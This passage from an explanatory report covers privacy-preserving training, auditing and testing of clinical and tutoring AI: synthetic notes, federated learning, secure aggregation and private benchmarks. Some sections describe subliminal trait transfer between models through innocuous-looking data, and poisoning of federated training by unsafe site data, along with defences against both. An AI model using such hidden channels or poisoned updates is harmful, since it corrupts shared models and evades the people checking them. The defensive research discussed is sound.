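2. It converts each section's terms into numbers, adds noise, and uses a model trained on public data to turn the result into a new list of terms.
3. A second model writes each section from the new terms and the sections it has already written.
4. The system writes several versions of the note and keeps the one that a third model finds most fluent.

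Term2Note requires full notes as well as terms, because the model in step 3 first trains on full notes with differential privacy. The team used about 122,000 notes for that training and then made synthetic versions of 204 others. Since the two groups do not overlap, the total ε is the larger of their two privacy budgets. A hospital that used the same notes for both purposes would have to add the budgets. The privacy guarantee applies to each note rather than to each patient.

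### Hospitals score texts by a public model

In private evolution, the model that generates the synthetic records never receives a private one. This public model writes a batch of texts, and a server sends each site a list of numbers representing the meaning of each text. The site finds which text is closest to each of its own records, counts the matches for each text and adds noise to the counts. The server combines the counts from all the sites and puts the texts with the highest totals into the next prompt as examples. After several rounds, the texts should resemble the private records.

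In *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the sites' scores into preference pairs. In their method, POPri, the generator writes ten texts for each prompt, and each site scores every text by its average similarity to the site's records. The server pairs the best text with the fifth-best and trains the generator on these pairs with DPO. The worst text would usually be too unlike the records to teach the generator much, and the second-best could easily have swapped places with the best because of noise.

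POPri was tested on summaries of biology papers, with each summary treated as a separate site. A small model was trained on the synthetic text, then scored on how often it correctly predicted the next token in real summaries. All the private methods in the table used ε = 1.

| Training | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None on these data | 60.6% |
| Federated training with differential privacy | 61.7% |
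| Private evolution | 66.3% |
| POPri | 68.6% |
| Real text, no privacy protection | 72.2% |

Relaxing ε to 7 made almost no difference, so noise probably wasn't what limited the method's performance. POPri also requires sites to upload much less than federated training does. In one comparison, each site uploaded 18,000 numbers per round with POPri, while federated training of even this small model required 82 million.

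Hospitals would have to adapt this arrangement because its noise hides each site's entire contribution. That works with thousands of sites, but the noise would overwhelm the scores from twenty hospitals. The hospitals could instead add noise to protect each patient, with thousands of patients as the contributors.

The sites can also choose only from what the public model writes. Hou and colleagues give the example of a model that writes only English when some sites' records are all in Spanish. Those sites still have to score the English texts, and their scores may push the generator in a useless direction. Similarly, if the model never describes a frail man whose kidneys are failing despite a normal creatinine result, the sites have no such text to score highly. Even if the model did describe him, POPri's average similarity would favour texts that resemble most of a hospital's records over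 one that closely matches a single unusual patient.

### Results on clinical notes

The most direct approach is to train the generator on full records with DP-SGD, the noisy training method from the previous section. Generating notes afterwards doesn't use any more of the privacy budget.

Wu and colleagues compared this approach with Term2Note and a version of private evolution, using a generator with 1 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on each set of synthetic notes to sort notes into 20 broad diagnosis groups, then tested each classifier on real notes. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. A classifier trained on real notes scored 57.0.

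| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term2Note, with terms protected | 51.9 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| DP-SGD on full notes | 51.1 | 49.3 | 48.6 |
| Private evolution | 40.9 | 48.1 | 40.7 |

Term2Note did best at every privacy budget, even though the other two methods received the real notes' diagnosis codes without any noise. But weaker privacy did not consistently give better results, which suggests that chance had a large effect. The test used only 204 notes, about 41 in each round. A larger generator might also have helped private evolution, which relies on prompts instead of training.

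The scores are also weak evidence of whether the notes make medical sense. Two physicians each checked 20 Term2Note notes made with ε = 5, and one found no problems in 45% of the notes. The problems they reported included conflicting medications and a note that called omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, an antibiotic. A classifier can still put such a note in the right broad group, but a discharge assistant trained on it could learn to give patients wrong advice about their medicines.

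### How much private information leaks

The privacy budget limits what an attacker could learn in the worst case. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, October 2026) measured what models revealed in an experiment. The researchers trained models on 5,000 simulated patient records and planted another 100, each listing a drug with an invented name, such as "Mabsartinib". Some planted records appeared once in the training data and others up to 64 times. The team then gave each model a planted record up to the drug's name and ranked the true name against 6,300 other invented names.

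The experiments compared methods that change the training records with methods that change the training process. In simple rewriting, a language model paraphrases every record. In privacy-aware rewriting, it also replaces rare or distinctive details with plausible fictional ones. The table shows how often the trained model ranked the true drug first.

| Method | Qwen, 4 billion parameters | gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters |
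|---|---|---|
| Training on the original records | 86% | 73% |
| Removing names, addresses and similar details | 87% | 68% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model | 24% | 6% |
| DP-SGD on the original records, ε = 8 | 0% | 0% |

Removing names and addresses gave the drugs almost no protection, because drug names are not among the usual identifying details. DP-SGD protected them best, but its models were worse at predicting new records than most of the others. Models trained on privacy-aware rewrites predicted new records almost as well as models trained on the originals.

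This makes privacy-aware rewriting attractive, but the rewriting model has to receive the full record. GPT-5.5 runs on its provider's computers, so a hospital using it would have to send its records out. The hospital could run the small Qwen model itself, but that model left many more of the drugs exposed. Rewriting also has no formal privacy guarantee, so any detail that the rewriter fails to recognise as distinctive ends up in the training data.

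The rewriter can also distort the medical content of a record. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, it replaced the invented drug with imatinib, a cancer drug, although the patient's only listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay. Another record described a 29-year-old woman who had undergone heart bypass surgery. The rewriter made her 42 and changed the operation to a less invasive procedure. Both changes make her harder to identify, but they also remove an unusual patient that a model could have learned from.

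### A drug interaction in 1 of 5,000 notes

Suppose a dangerous drug interaction appears in 1 of every 5,000 real notes, and a generator that reproduces this rate exactly writes 10,000 synthetic ones. On average, two of them will contain the interaction, but there may be none. If *p* is the share of notes with the interaction and *n* is the number of notes, the chance of having none is

$$P(\text{none})=(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

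The chance that the synthetic notes contain no examples of the interaction is about 14%. A random sample of 10,000 real notes would carry the same risk, so the generator does not cause it. But if the generator makes the interaction ten times rarer, the chance rises to about 82%.

| How often the generator writes the interaction | Expected in 10,000 notes | Chance of none | Notes needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
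|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000, as in real notes | 2 | 14% | About 15,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 | 82% | About 150,000 |

Most of the methods described here could make rare cases rarer in synthetic records. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single note, and average similarity scores favour typical texts. Privacy-aware rewriting deliberately removes distinctive details. Term2Note's last step may also contribute, because the version of a note that gets the best fluency score from a model is the most predictable one.

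Generating 150,000 notes is affordable, but the assistant would learn very little from one or two examples of the interaction among them. If the generator produces no notes about the interaction, a larger dataset will not help. A developer who knows about the interaction can request it directly with either the Cologne or the NHS England method, for example by asking for 200 notes about patients with failing kidneys who take ramipril and ibuprofen.

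In a set of 10,000 notes, those 200 would make the combination a hundred times more common than in reality. The assistant might then refer too many patients to a clinician, including people who take the same drugs safely. Adding notes about similar patients with healthy kidneys should help it learn the difference. But developers cannot request notes about an interaction that nobody has recognised yet. The evidence for it exists only in real records, and a generator that smooths out unusual cases is likely to lose it.

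### Simulated students

Schools could avoid using real pupils' conversations by having a language model play the pupil. A developer could then train an AI tutor on the simulated conversations, or use the simulated pupils to compare versions of the tutor. This only works if the simulated pupils make the mistakes that real pupils make.

*INSIDE the Student's Mind* (Niousha, Kang and Norouzi, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones in an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students can resubmit each exercise until their code passes every test, and an AI tutor comments on their failed attempts. On typical exercises, the real students passed few tests in their early attempts and improved sharply near the end. Models that the researchers had only prompted to continue a student's work passed about 80% of the tests from the first attempt.

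Training on real students' work made the simulations much more realistic. The researchers used 6,911 submissions from 445 students and tested the models on students from another term. The table shows the distance between the simulated and real distributions of test results, where 0 means they are identical.

| Simulated student | Exercises also used in training | New exercises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.60 | 0.52 |
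| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, prompted | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on real submissions | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on submissions and inferred thoughts | 0.05 | 0.04 |

GPT-5 was the least realistic of these, probably because it is too good at programming to fail convincingly. For the last row, GPT-5 looked at what each student did next and wrote what the student might have been thinking. The trained model then wrote similar thoughts before its code. Only 52% to 57% of its stated intentions matched the changes real students made, so it imitated students' results better than their reasoning.

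The most realistic simulated students therefore needed real students' work, which brings back the original privacy problem. A provider bound by the teachers' union standard could not use work from its customers' pupils. It could simulate students without such work, but prompting alone produced students who were far too capable.

Simulating what students like is a separate problem. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) released TutorDuel, a dataset made without real students, in which a language model plays students from short written profiles. For each question, the model compares answers in six teaching styles, such as worked examples or guiding questions, and chooses the one that the student would prefer.

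Two of the researchers also judged which answer an imaginary student would prefer in 204 pairs. The model's choices matched one researcher's 74% of the time and the other's 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. So the model can predict what two adults think an imaginary student would like. Puech and colleagues warn that TutorDuel is a testbed for learning algorithms, not evidence of what real students prefer. They add that the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches best.

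A school could use TutorDuel to compare ways of adapting to pupils' choices, but it should not train its tutor on the dataset's choices as if real pupils had made them. The dataset also offers little help with the girl whose stepfather locked her out, because it covers how students like to have things explained, and a pupil in danger may need a response she would not choose.

### What an auditor can learn from a copy

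When a developer trains the assistant only on synthetic notes, an auditor can do almost everything that privacy prevents with real records. They can read the notes, send them to a kidney specialist, correct a note that calls omeprazole an antibiotic, and retrain the assistant to see what changes. A second team can repeat the work with the same files. But if the model that generated the notes was trained on private records, only the hospital can trace an error back to the real note or training setting that caused it.

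The auditor also cannot tell from the synthetic notes what is missing. If 10,000 notes contain no cases of a drug interaction, the hospital may never have had one, the sample may have missed them by chance, or the generator may have left them out. To find out, someone inside the hospital would have to count the cases in the real archive. Testing the assistant on more notes from the same generator would not help, because those notes would probably have the same gap.

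Judging the notes by their apparent quality can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues used a strong language model to score rewritten records for privacy and quality. Its privacy scores closely matched the measured leaks, but the rewrites it rated higher for quality tended to produce models that were worse at predicting records from the original collection, which was itself simulated.

Some influences may not be visible in the text. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through generated data that appears unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment. Researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared reliably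 in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, the adapter method that hospitals are most likely to use.

The effect seems to depend heavily on how closely the two models are related. In most experiments both start from the same model, and even then *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between two different models, OLMo and Qwen, in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) reported statistically significant transfer between small models with different starting weights, and even between different model families.

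In a hospital, a generator that reassures patients slightly too readily might pass this habit to an assistant trained on its notes, even if the notes look harmless. These experiments involved preferences for things such as animals, trees and colours, so they do not show that clinical habits spread in the same way. It is still sensible to generate the notes with a model from one family and train an assistant from another. A hospital that rewrote its notes with a local Qwen model and then trained a Qwen assistant on them would not have this protection.

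*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that detects and blocks such transfer without knowing which trait to look for. The tests used a single Qwen model with adapters, and the method assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks. That assumption might not hold for a generator that became too reassuring only when a patient's kidneys were failing.

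## How are faults found in training data that nobody may read in full?

When hospitals train a model together, each can read its own records, but nobody can read them all. A site may contribute wrong, outdated or harmful examples, by accident or on purpose. One site's unsafe data can make the shared model less safe, and in medical models even a small amount of bad data can matter.

Suppose a guideline has lowered the dose of a blood thinner for patients with weak kidneys, but one of twenty hospitals that share a discharge assistant never updated its letter template. Thousands of its discharge letters still recommend the old dose, and the assistant has started to repeat it. The letters don't look malicious, because they are polite and fluent and the dose was correct when somebody wrote the template.

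### Filtering at the site

The hospital itself could catch the fault before training. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FedDetox*, designed a filter that each site runs on its own preference pairs:

1. The developer trains a small classifier, with 25 million parameters, to imitate a safety classifier with 8 billion. The small one can run on a phone.
2. Each site runs the small classifier on its prompts and flags those that are probably unsafe.
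3. For each flagged prompt, the site makes a stock refusal the preferred answer and the original unsafe answer the rejected one.
4. Federated DPO then proceeds as usual on the corrected pairs.

One test of the filter used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and ten simulated sites, where 40% of the prompts were harmful. The original model complied with 10.8% of openly harmful requests. Federated training raised that rate to 30.8% without the filter and to 14.0% with it. When the flagged pairs were deleted instead of corrected, the rate was 25.6%, so most of the benefit came from teaching the model to refuse.

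The filter did less for accuracy, recovering less than half of what the model lost by training on the unfiltered mixture. On a test of common misconceptions, the model scored 45.8% after training on clean data, 33.9% after training on the unfiltered mixture and 38.9% with the filter.

FedDetox would not catch the old dose, because its classifier checks only the prompt and the error is in the answer. It might also wrongly flag the girl's message about her stepfather if the message resembled unsafe content. It would then pair the message with a stock refusal, which would train the school tutor to turn her away. Staff at the site should therefore read the flagged examples before training. A hospital could write its own filter that searches for the drug, a poor kidney result and the old dose, but only after somebody there has noticed that the guideline changed.

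### Averaging rules that discount outliers

In ordinary federated averaging, the server receives each site's changes separately and can compare them. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, describe three rules that reduce the influence of unusual changes. The trimmed mean takes each weight in turn, drops the highest and lowest few values and averages the rest. Krum adopts the changes of a single site, the one closest to its neighbours. It gives each site *i* a score,

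$$\text{score}(u_i)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2$$

where *u*ᵢ is the site's set of changes and 𝒩ᵢ contains the *n* − *f* − 2 other sites nearest to it. Here *n* is the number of sites and *f* is the number of bad ones the server expects. The lowest score wins.

In FLTrust, the third rule, the server trains on a small trusted dataset and compares each site's changes with its own. It ignores changes that point the opposite way, rescales the rest to the same length, and gives more weight to those that point in a more similar direction to its own.

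Suppose five hospitals change one weight by +0.1, +0.2, +0.25, +0.4 and −0.8. Lowering this weight makes the assistant refer more patients to a clinician. The server is configured for one bad site, and its own trusted data gives a change of +0.1.

| Rule | Shared change | Effect of the −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.03 | Counts in full |
| Trimmed mean | +0.18 | None |
| Krum | +0.20 | None |
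| FLTrust | +0.10 | None |

The last three rules, like the median in the earlier example, would block an attacker but would also block an honest hospital with mostly frail patients. FLTrust's result depends heavily on who picks the trusted data. If the server had used cases of frail patients and its own change had been −0.1, the result would have been −0.1, and the other four hospitals would have had no effect on it.

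To help tell the two apart, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar suggest letting a few trusted sites define a safe range, or checking a site's preferences on questions with known safe answers. They concede that neither solves the problem. A children's hospital would still look unusual if all the trusted sites treated adults.

These rules would probably miss the old dose too, because most of that hospital's letters are ordinary and its changes should resemble everyone else's. They could make matters worse if nineteen hospitals still used the old dose and one had adopted the new guideline, because the hospital that was right would be the outlier.

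Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tested six such rules on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with ten simulated participants, three of them with unsafe data. The rules barely helped, because the changes from safe and unsafe participants looked alike. In a more varied group of ten, Krum gave two harmless participants no weight.

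### Further safety training by the server

Ye and colleagues proposed repairing the finished model without looking for the bad participants. After the last round, the server trains the model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mix of dangerous requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful answers. The server can take these examples from public datasets, have another model write them, or have the damaged model write them with a reminder to be safe.

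The safety scores below come from a model that judged the answers to harmful requests. The helpfulness scores come from a standard test of general ability.

| Training | Safety, out of 100 | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe participants | 66 | 4.2 |
| Three unsafe participants, plain averaging | 26 | 4.1 |
| Best of the six averaging rules | 28 | 4.2 |
| Plain averaging, then public safety examples | 44 | 4.1 |
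| Plain averaging, then examples by another model | 84 | 4.2 |
| Plain averaging, then examples by the damaged model | 73 | 3.7 |

In another setting, one averaging rule gained up to 15 points on a cruder measure that searches for refusal phrases, but the server's training gained far more.

The repaired model scored higher than one trained with no unsafe participants, so the extra training probably taught new safe behaviour as well as undoing the harm. The method works best for faults that the coordinators can anticipate, such as compliance with dangerous requests. General safety examples would not correct the model's dose for a blood thinner. If a pharmacist told the coordinators about the new guideline, they could add examples with the correct dose and repair the model without knowing which hospital caused the error. But this training has to come last, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken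 safety training, and in the next round the hospital with the old template would teach the model the old dose again.

### How secure aggregation hides each site's changes

The averaging rules need each site's changes separately, but secure aggregation shows the server only their sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) starts with a simple version in which each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One participant adds the mask to its change and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the masked changes.

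The three hospitals in the earlier example changed a weight by +0.2, +0.1 and −0.8. Multiplied by ten, these changes become the whole numbers +2, +1 and −8. The large and medium hospitals agree on the number 37, the large and small ones on 52, and the medium and small ones on 14.

| Hospital | Real change | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 | +37, +52 | 91 |
| Medium | 1 | −37, +14 | −22 |
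| Small | −8 | −52, −14 | −74 |
| **Sum** | **−5** | **0** | **−5** |

The server receives 91, −22 and −74, from which it can compute only the sum of the real changes, −5. In the actual protocol, the numbers also wrap around a fixed range, as hours do on a clock, so a masked number reveals nothing about the original.

If the small hospital's connection fails, the other two numbers add up to 69 instead of 3, because two masks no longer cancel. In the full protocol, each participant therefore splits its secrets into pieces and gives them to the others, who can together rebuild the missing masks. But a server could then falsely report that a hospital had dropped out and use the rebuilt masks to uncover its change. To prevent this, each participant adds a second, private mask, and the others will help remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both. The protocol still works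 if a third of the participants drop out.

Bonawitz and colleagues assume in their security analysis that all participants follow the protocol honestly, and the protocol does not check the quality of their data. The server cannot see that one hospital sent −8, so it cannot trim that value or measure its distance from the others. It also cannot later find out which hospital caused a particular change in the model.

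### Checking changes that stay hidden

Some systems require each site to prove that its change to the model is within a set size limit, without revealing the change. This stops a site from sending an enormous change, but a change within the limit can still teach the model the old dose.

Kasyap and colleagues' system, PRoVeFL, can run the more elaborate rules. It works roughly as follows for Krum:

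1. Each site multiplies its changes by a random number that all sites share and no server knows. It encrypts the result and divides it among several servers.
2. The servers calculate the distances between the sites' changes while the changes remain encrypted.
3. They jointly decrypt only the distances. Every distance is larger or smaller by the same factor, so their order is correct and Krum picks the same site as usual.
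4. Each server publishes a proof of its calculation for the others to check.

The changes stay private and the result can be trusted as long as at least one server is honest. A small image classifier's accuracy fell only slightly from about 90% when 40% of the sites were malicious. The protocol in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also keeps the changes private and lets others verify that the server excluded outliers by the agreed rule, even if the server is dishonest.

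The volume of data exchanged is a serious obstacle for language models. With a model of 100,000 weights, PRoVeFL's version of Krum exchanged 0.11 gigabytes for ten sites and 26 gigabytes for 200. The largest model in the tests had 818,000 weights, while the adapter that Jiang, Liu and Sarkar use as an example has about 168 million. If the volume grew in proportion to the number of weights, ten hospitals training that adapter would exchange about 185 gigabytes each time they combined their changes.

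An encrypted version of Krum would have the same weaknesses even if the encryption added no overhead. The rules that Ye and colleagues tested barely helped when the server could inspect every change, and encrypting the changes does not make the rules better at recognising bad data.

### Hardware that records which code ran

Another way to reconcile privacy with checking is to run the server's code in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the computer's operator should not be able to read or alter. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) explains how participants can verify the code. The developer publishes it along with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does. The hardware signs a statement of which code is running, and each participant's device checks that statement against the published hash before sending data.

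In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), Eichner, Ramage and colleagues at Google proposed combining this hardware with open-source code so that outsiders can verify how a server processes people's data. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) sketches how to extend this design to large language models. A hospital federation could run an averaging rule in such an environment, where the code could read each hospital's changes but the operator could not.

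The server's hardware cannot show what happened at each site. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to the hospitals. Each step, such as cleaning the data, training, adding privacy noise or averaging, runs in a protected area, and the hardware then signs a record containing hashes of the step's input, code and output. The output of one step should be the input of the next, so an auditor can link the records by matching hashes. If a hospital skips the cleaning step, the auditor can tell without reading the data, because the hash of the training data will not match any output of the cleaning code.

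The system slowed training by less than 12%. Only the manufacturer can make the small changes to the processor's built-in software that the full design needs, so the tests used a substitute with slightly weaker security. An auditor could also use the records to confirm that the agreed noise code for differential privacy ran, which the auditor could not tell from the finished weights.

But Guo and colleagues do not try to detect data that was bad before training began. The hospital with the old template could run every approved step and produce flawless records for a model that recommends the wrong dose. The records would help once somebody suspected the hospital, because the hash ties the hospital to the exact files it used. It could not correct its letters and claim they had always been right. The federation could also ask it to run an approved search for the old dose on those files and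 return a signed count.

### Reading a generator's samples

Engineers often find faults in data by reading a few examples. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for data they cannot see. They train a generator on the private data, using federated training and differential privacy, and read the synthetic examples it produces. They can train it on only some of the data, such as the cases that the main model gets wrong.

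The first experiment simulated a phone keyboard with posts from 342,477 users of a programming website. The researchers introduced a bug that joined the first two words of 10% of sentences, so the keyboard's model treated "i have" as one unknown word. An engineer would notice that unknown words had increased, but not why. The researchers then trained a generator only on the unknown words. Without the bug, its most likely outputs were programming terms such as "regex". With the bug, they were "i have" and "i am", which made the cause obvious. The privacy budget was ε = 9.22, a weak guarantee.

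The second experiment simulated an app that reads handwriting, with a bug that swapped black and white on half the phones. The researchers trained one image generator on data from users for whom the app worked well and another on data from users for whom it worked badly. Comparing the two sets of images revealed the bug, even though the generated characters were crude. The simulation had only 3,400 users and gave no meaningful privacy, but the researchers calculated that an app with two million users could achieve an ε of about 1.5 to 2.4.

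As with POPri, a federation of twenty hospitals would have to protect individual patients instead of whole sites. It might train a generator only on letters that mention the blood thinner. A pharmacist could then read the generated samples and notice the old dose, but somebody would first have to suspect that drug. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs further work for bugs that affect only a small part of the data, and one hospital's template is such a case.

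Generators for clinical text have improved since 2019, and the private methods in the previous section could supply the samples. But a generator makes its own mistakes, so a wrong dose in a sample is a reason to search the real letters for the same error, but does not prove it is there.

### How hospitals have found faults in practice

Hospitals training models together on medical images have mostly relied on simpler checks. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a model to outline brain tumours. The project involved 71 clinical sites, according to *OpenFL*, which describes its software. Wrong labels at one site showed up as low scores on that site's own validation cases, but the team found subtler faults only after training. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world federated learning in radiology*,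 connected six German university hospitals to find signs of disease in lung scans. The team identified bad data only because the model performed worse at particular sites, and then inspected that data by hand.

A low score would be a weak sign that a hospital's letters give the old dose. The letters might conflict with the shared model on only one drug, so the overall score would hardly move. A hospital with unusual patients could also have a low score. But a low score leads somebody to read the records before the federation discounts the hospital, which an averaging rule does not.

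*Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* describes a more precise check, used in a project on heart scans. The hospitals could not share the images, but they could share the positions of the points their doctors had marked on them. These positions should form a similar pattern at every hospital, and by comparing them the team discovered that two labels had been swapped.

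Doses could serve the same purpose in discharge letters. Each hospital could count how often it recommends each dose of the blood thinner at each level of kidney function, leave out or blur very small counts, and send the table to the coordinators. The table from the hospital with the old template would differ from the others. If all twenty hospitals used the old dose, their tables would match, and the coordinators would have to compare them with the current guideline to find the error.

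### Tracing and removing the old dose

The first person to notice the old dose may be a pharmacist at another hospital who corrects the assistant's draft, but that pharmacist cannot tell where the dose came from. The coordinators cannot tell from the hospitals' changes either, even without secure aggregation, because an adapter is a list of millions of numbers with no label for any drug. They can ask every hospital to search its training letters for the old dose and report how many matches it finds. If the dose came from a template, one hospital would find thousands of matches and the others perhaps a handful.

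Only the hospital that holds the letters can correct them, and correcting them does not change the shared model. Subtracting the hospital's past changes from the model would not reliably help, because every later round of training started from a model that already contained them. With secure aggregation, the server would not have those changes to subtract. The most reliable remedy is to go back to a version of the model saved before the faulty letters entered training and repeat the later rounds with the corrected letters, which takes time at all twenty hospitals.

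Training the current model on examples with the new dose takes much less computation. But the assistant may learn the right dose for typical patients and still give the old dose for unusual patients, such as the frail man whose creatinine looks normal. The federation would have to test the repaired model on patients like him, whose records are still spread across twenty hospitals.

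## How can a model be tested and watched on cases outsiders cannot see?

A developer who repairs the discharge assistant can immediately test it on public or invented cases. Those cases may not include anyone like the frail man whose creatinine looks normal, and the hospitals that treat such patients cannot send out their records. The developer can instead send the test to the hospitals, which can run it on their own records and return only the scores. Some faults will still get through, so someone also has to monitor the assistant in use, even though its conversations are as private as the records.

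### What public benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. The best known for health conversations is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 checks which criteria each answer meets.

HealthBench no longer separates current models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), which combines several medical benchmarks into an index, dropped it for that reason after trying it on eight models. The index instead uses HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' conversations with AI models. As with the tutor's rubric, the score is the share of available points earned. *MDIA* (2026) reports scores of 43.7 out of 100 for answers written by physicians and 48.1 for GPT-5.4. The table shows how some newer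 models scored on parts of the test that matter for discharge advice. The last row is the median for the index's ten highest-ranked models.

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Planning and giving treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 |
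| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 57.5 | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 39.1 |
| Median of ten | 69.1 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 53.0 |

All ten models did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. A discharge assistant with the same strengths and weaknesses would write kind, clear advice but sometimes fail to notice that the patient's kidneys were getting worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in the overall index but had the lowest safety score of the ten, so a hospital should check safety scores as well as the overall ranking.

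Some of the points missing from a score of 63 may have been for minor details, so the score does not mean that 37% of the answers were dangerous. PhysicianBench, another part of the index, has 100 cases in a simulated electronic record. It is stricter because a model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint.

Public benchmarks are also a weak guide to a particular hospital. Of the 338 tasks in the index whose location *InclusionMed* could determine, 318 were set in the United States. None of the five benchmarks is mainly about helping patients and the public. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) object that HealthBench rewards exhaustive, cautious answers from a model working alone, while clinicians want an assistant that works with them. Nigam Shah, a member of that team, told Fierce Healthcare that the two projects were "highly complementary" because HealthBench covers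 situations outside health systems.

Developers may also have trained on the public questions, on purpose or by accident, which would make the scores less informative. A hospital can reasonably use these benchmarks to rule out weak models, but not to find out whether the assistant will repeat the old blood thinner dose in the hospital's own letter template.

### Tests on private records

MedHELM tests models on tasks closer to a hospital's work. Bedi and colleagues worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 medical tasks, including writing discharge notes and home care instructions, and assembled 35 benchmarks to cover the list's main areas. Of these, 14 are public, seven require permission and 14 are private. Few existing tests covered administrative work, so the team built private datasets with Stanford's hospitals for jobs such as sorting referrals and scheduling.

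The nine models in the study scored between 0.74 and 0.85 out of 1 for writing clinical notes and between 0.76 and 0.89 for communicating with patients, but only 0.53 to 0.63 for administration. The same kinds of model get about 99% on medical licensing questions, so a hospital that relied on exam results would have missed this weakness. The researchers suggest that administrative work may involve data unlike anything in the models' training. Some of the gap may come from the tests, since each area uses different tasks and scoring methods. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

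Keeping the records private protects patients and stops developers from training on the questions, but it also stops outsiders from repeating the test. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) points out that some of MedHELM's datasets are available only to the organisations that hold them. Stanford's results also describe only how models perform at Stanford, so a hospital in Aarau or Brooklyn would need to run the same kind of test on its own patients' records.

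### Sending the test to each hospital

MedPerf is a free platform for doing this at many hospitals at once. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe how a test works:

1. A committee, which can include clinicians, regulators and patients' representatives, defines the task. It supplies one program that prepares the records and another that computes the scores.
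2. Each hospital runs the first program on its own records, checks the result and tells a central server that it has a suitable dataset. The records stay where they are.
3. A developer packages its model so that every hospital can run it in the same way.
4. Each hospital downloads the model and runs it on the prepared cases. The scoring program compares the output with the correct answers that the hospital's staff have recorded.
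5. The hospital looks at the scores and decides whether to send them to the server.

A few test scores reveal much less about patients than the weight changes that sites send out in federated training. The hospital can also run the test offline, which makes it easier to confirm what data leaves the building.

In its largest reported use, MedPerf tested 41 models that outline brain tumours at 32 sites on six continents. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* that the models performed well at unfamiliar hospitals on average but failed badly on some kinds of data. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that one model in related tumour research was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another. A developer that tested only at the better site would have missed this gap. According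 to MLCommons, the industry and academic consortium behind MedPerf, 51 institutions had joined a follow-up study by August 2024.

All this evidence comes from medical images, where a doctor can draw the correct outline in advance, but there is no single correct discharge letter. The committee could instead test narrow behaviours that a program can check. For example, it could select every patient whose creatinine rose by half during the stay and count the drafts in which the model referred the case to a clinician. A person or a grading model would have to judge whether the rest of each letter is safe, and do so inside the hospital, because the drafts repeat information from the records.

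Early users of MedPerf also found that it recorded too little about errors, so hospitals struggled to find out why a run had failed. It gave the organisers so little information about each dataset that they had to check by hand whether it suited the test.

### Testing a tutor on real pupils

Schools appear to have no equivalent of MedPerf. Researchers usually test tutors on public exercises, simulated pupils or a single group of volunteers. Adak and colleagues found that only 9 of the 88 studies they surveyed covered the whole process of working out what a learner knows, choosing how to teach and measuring an outcome. They cite one five-month trial in high schools, in which pupils whose practice problems adapted to them did better on an unaided final exam than pupils given a fixed sequence. That trial measured learning properly, but it didn't test how a tutor responds when a pupil discloses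 harm.

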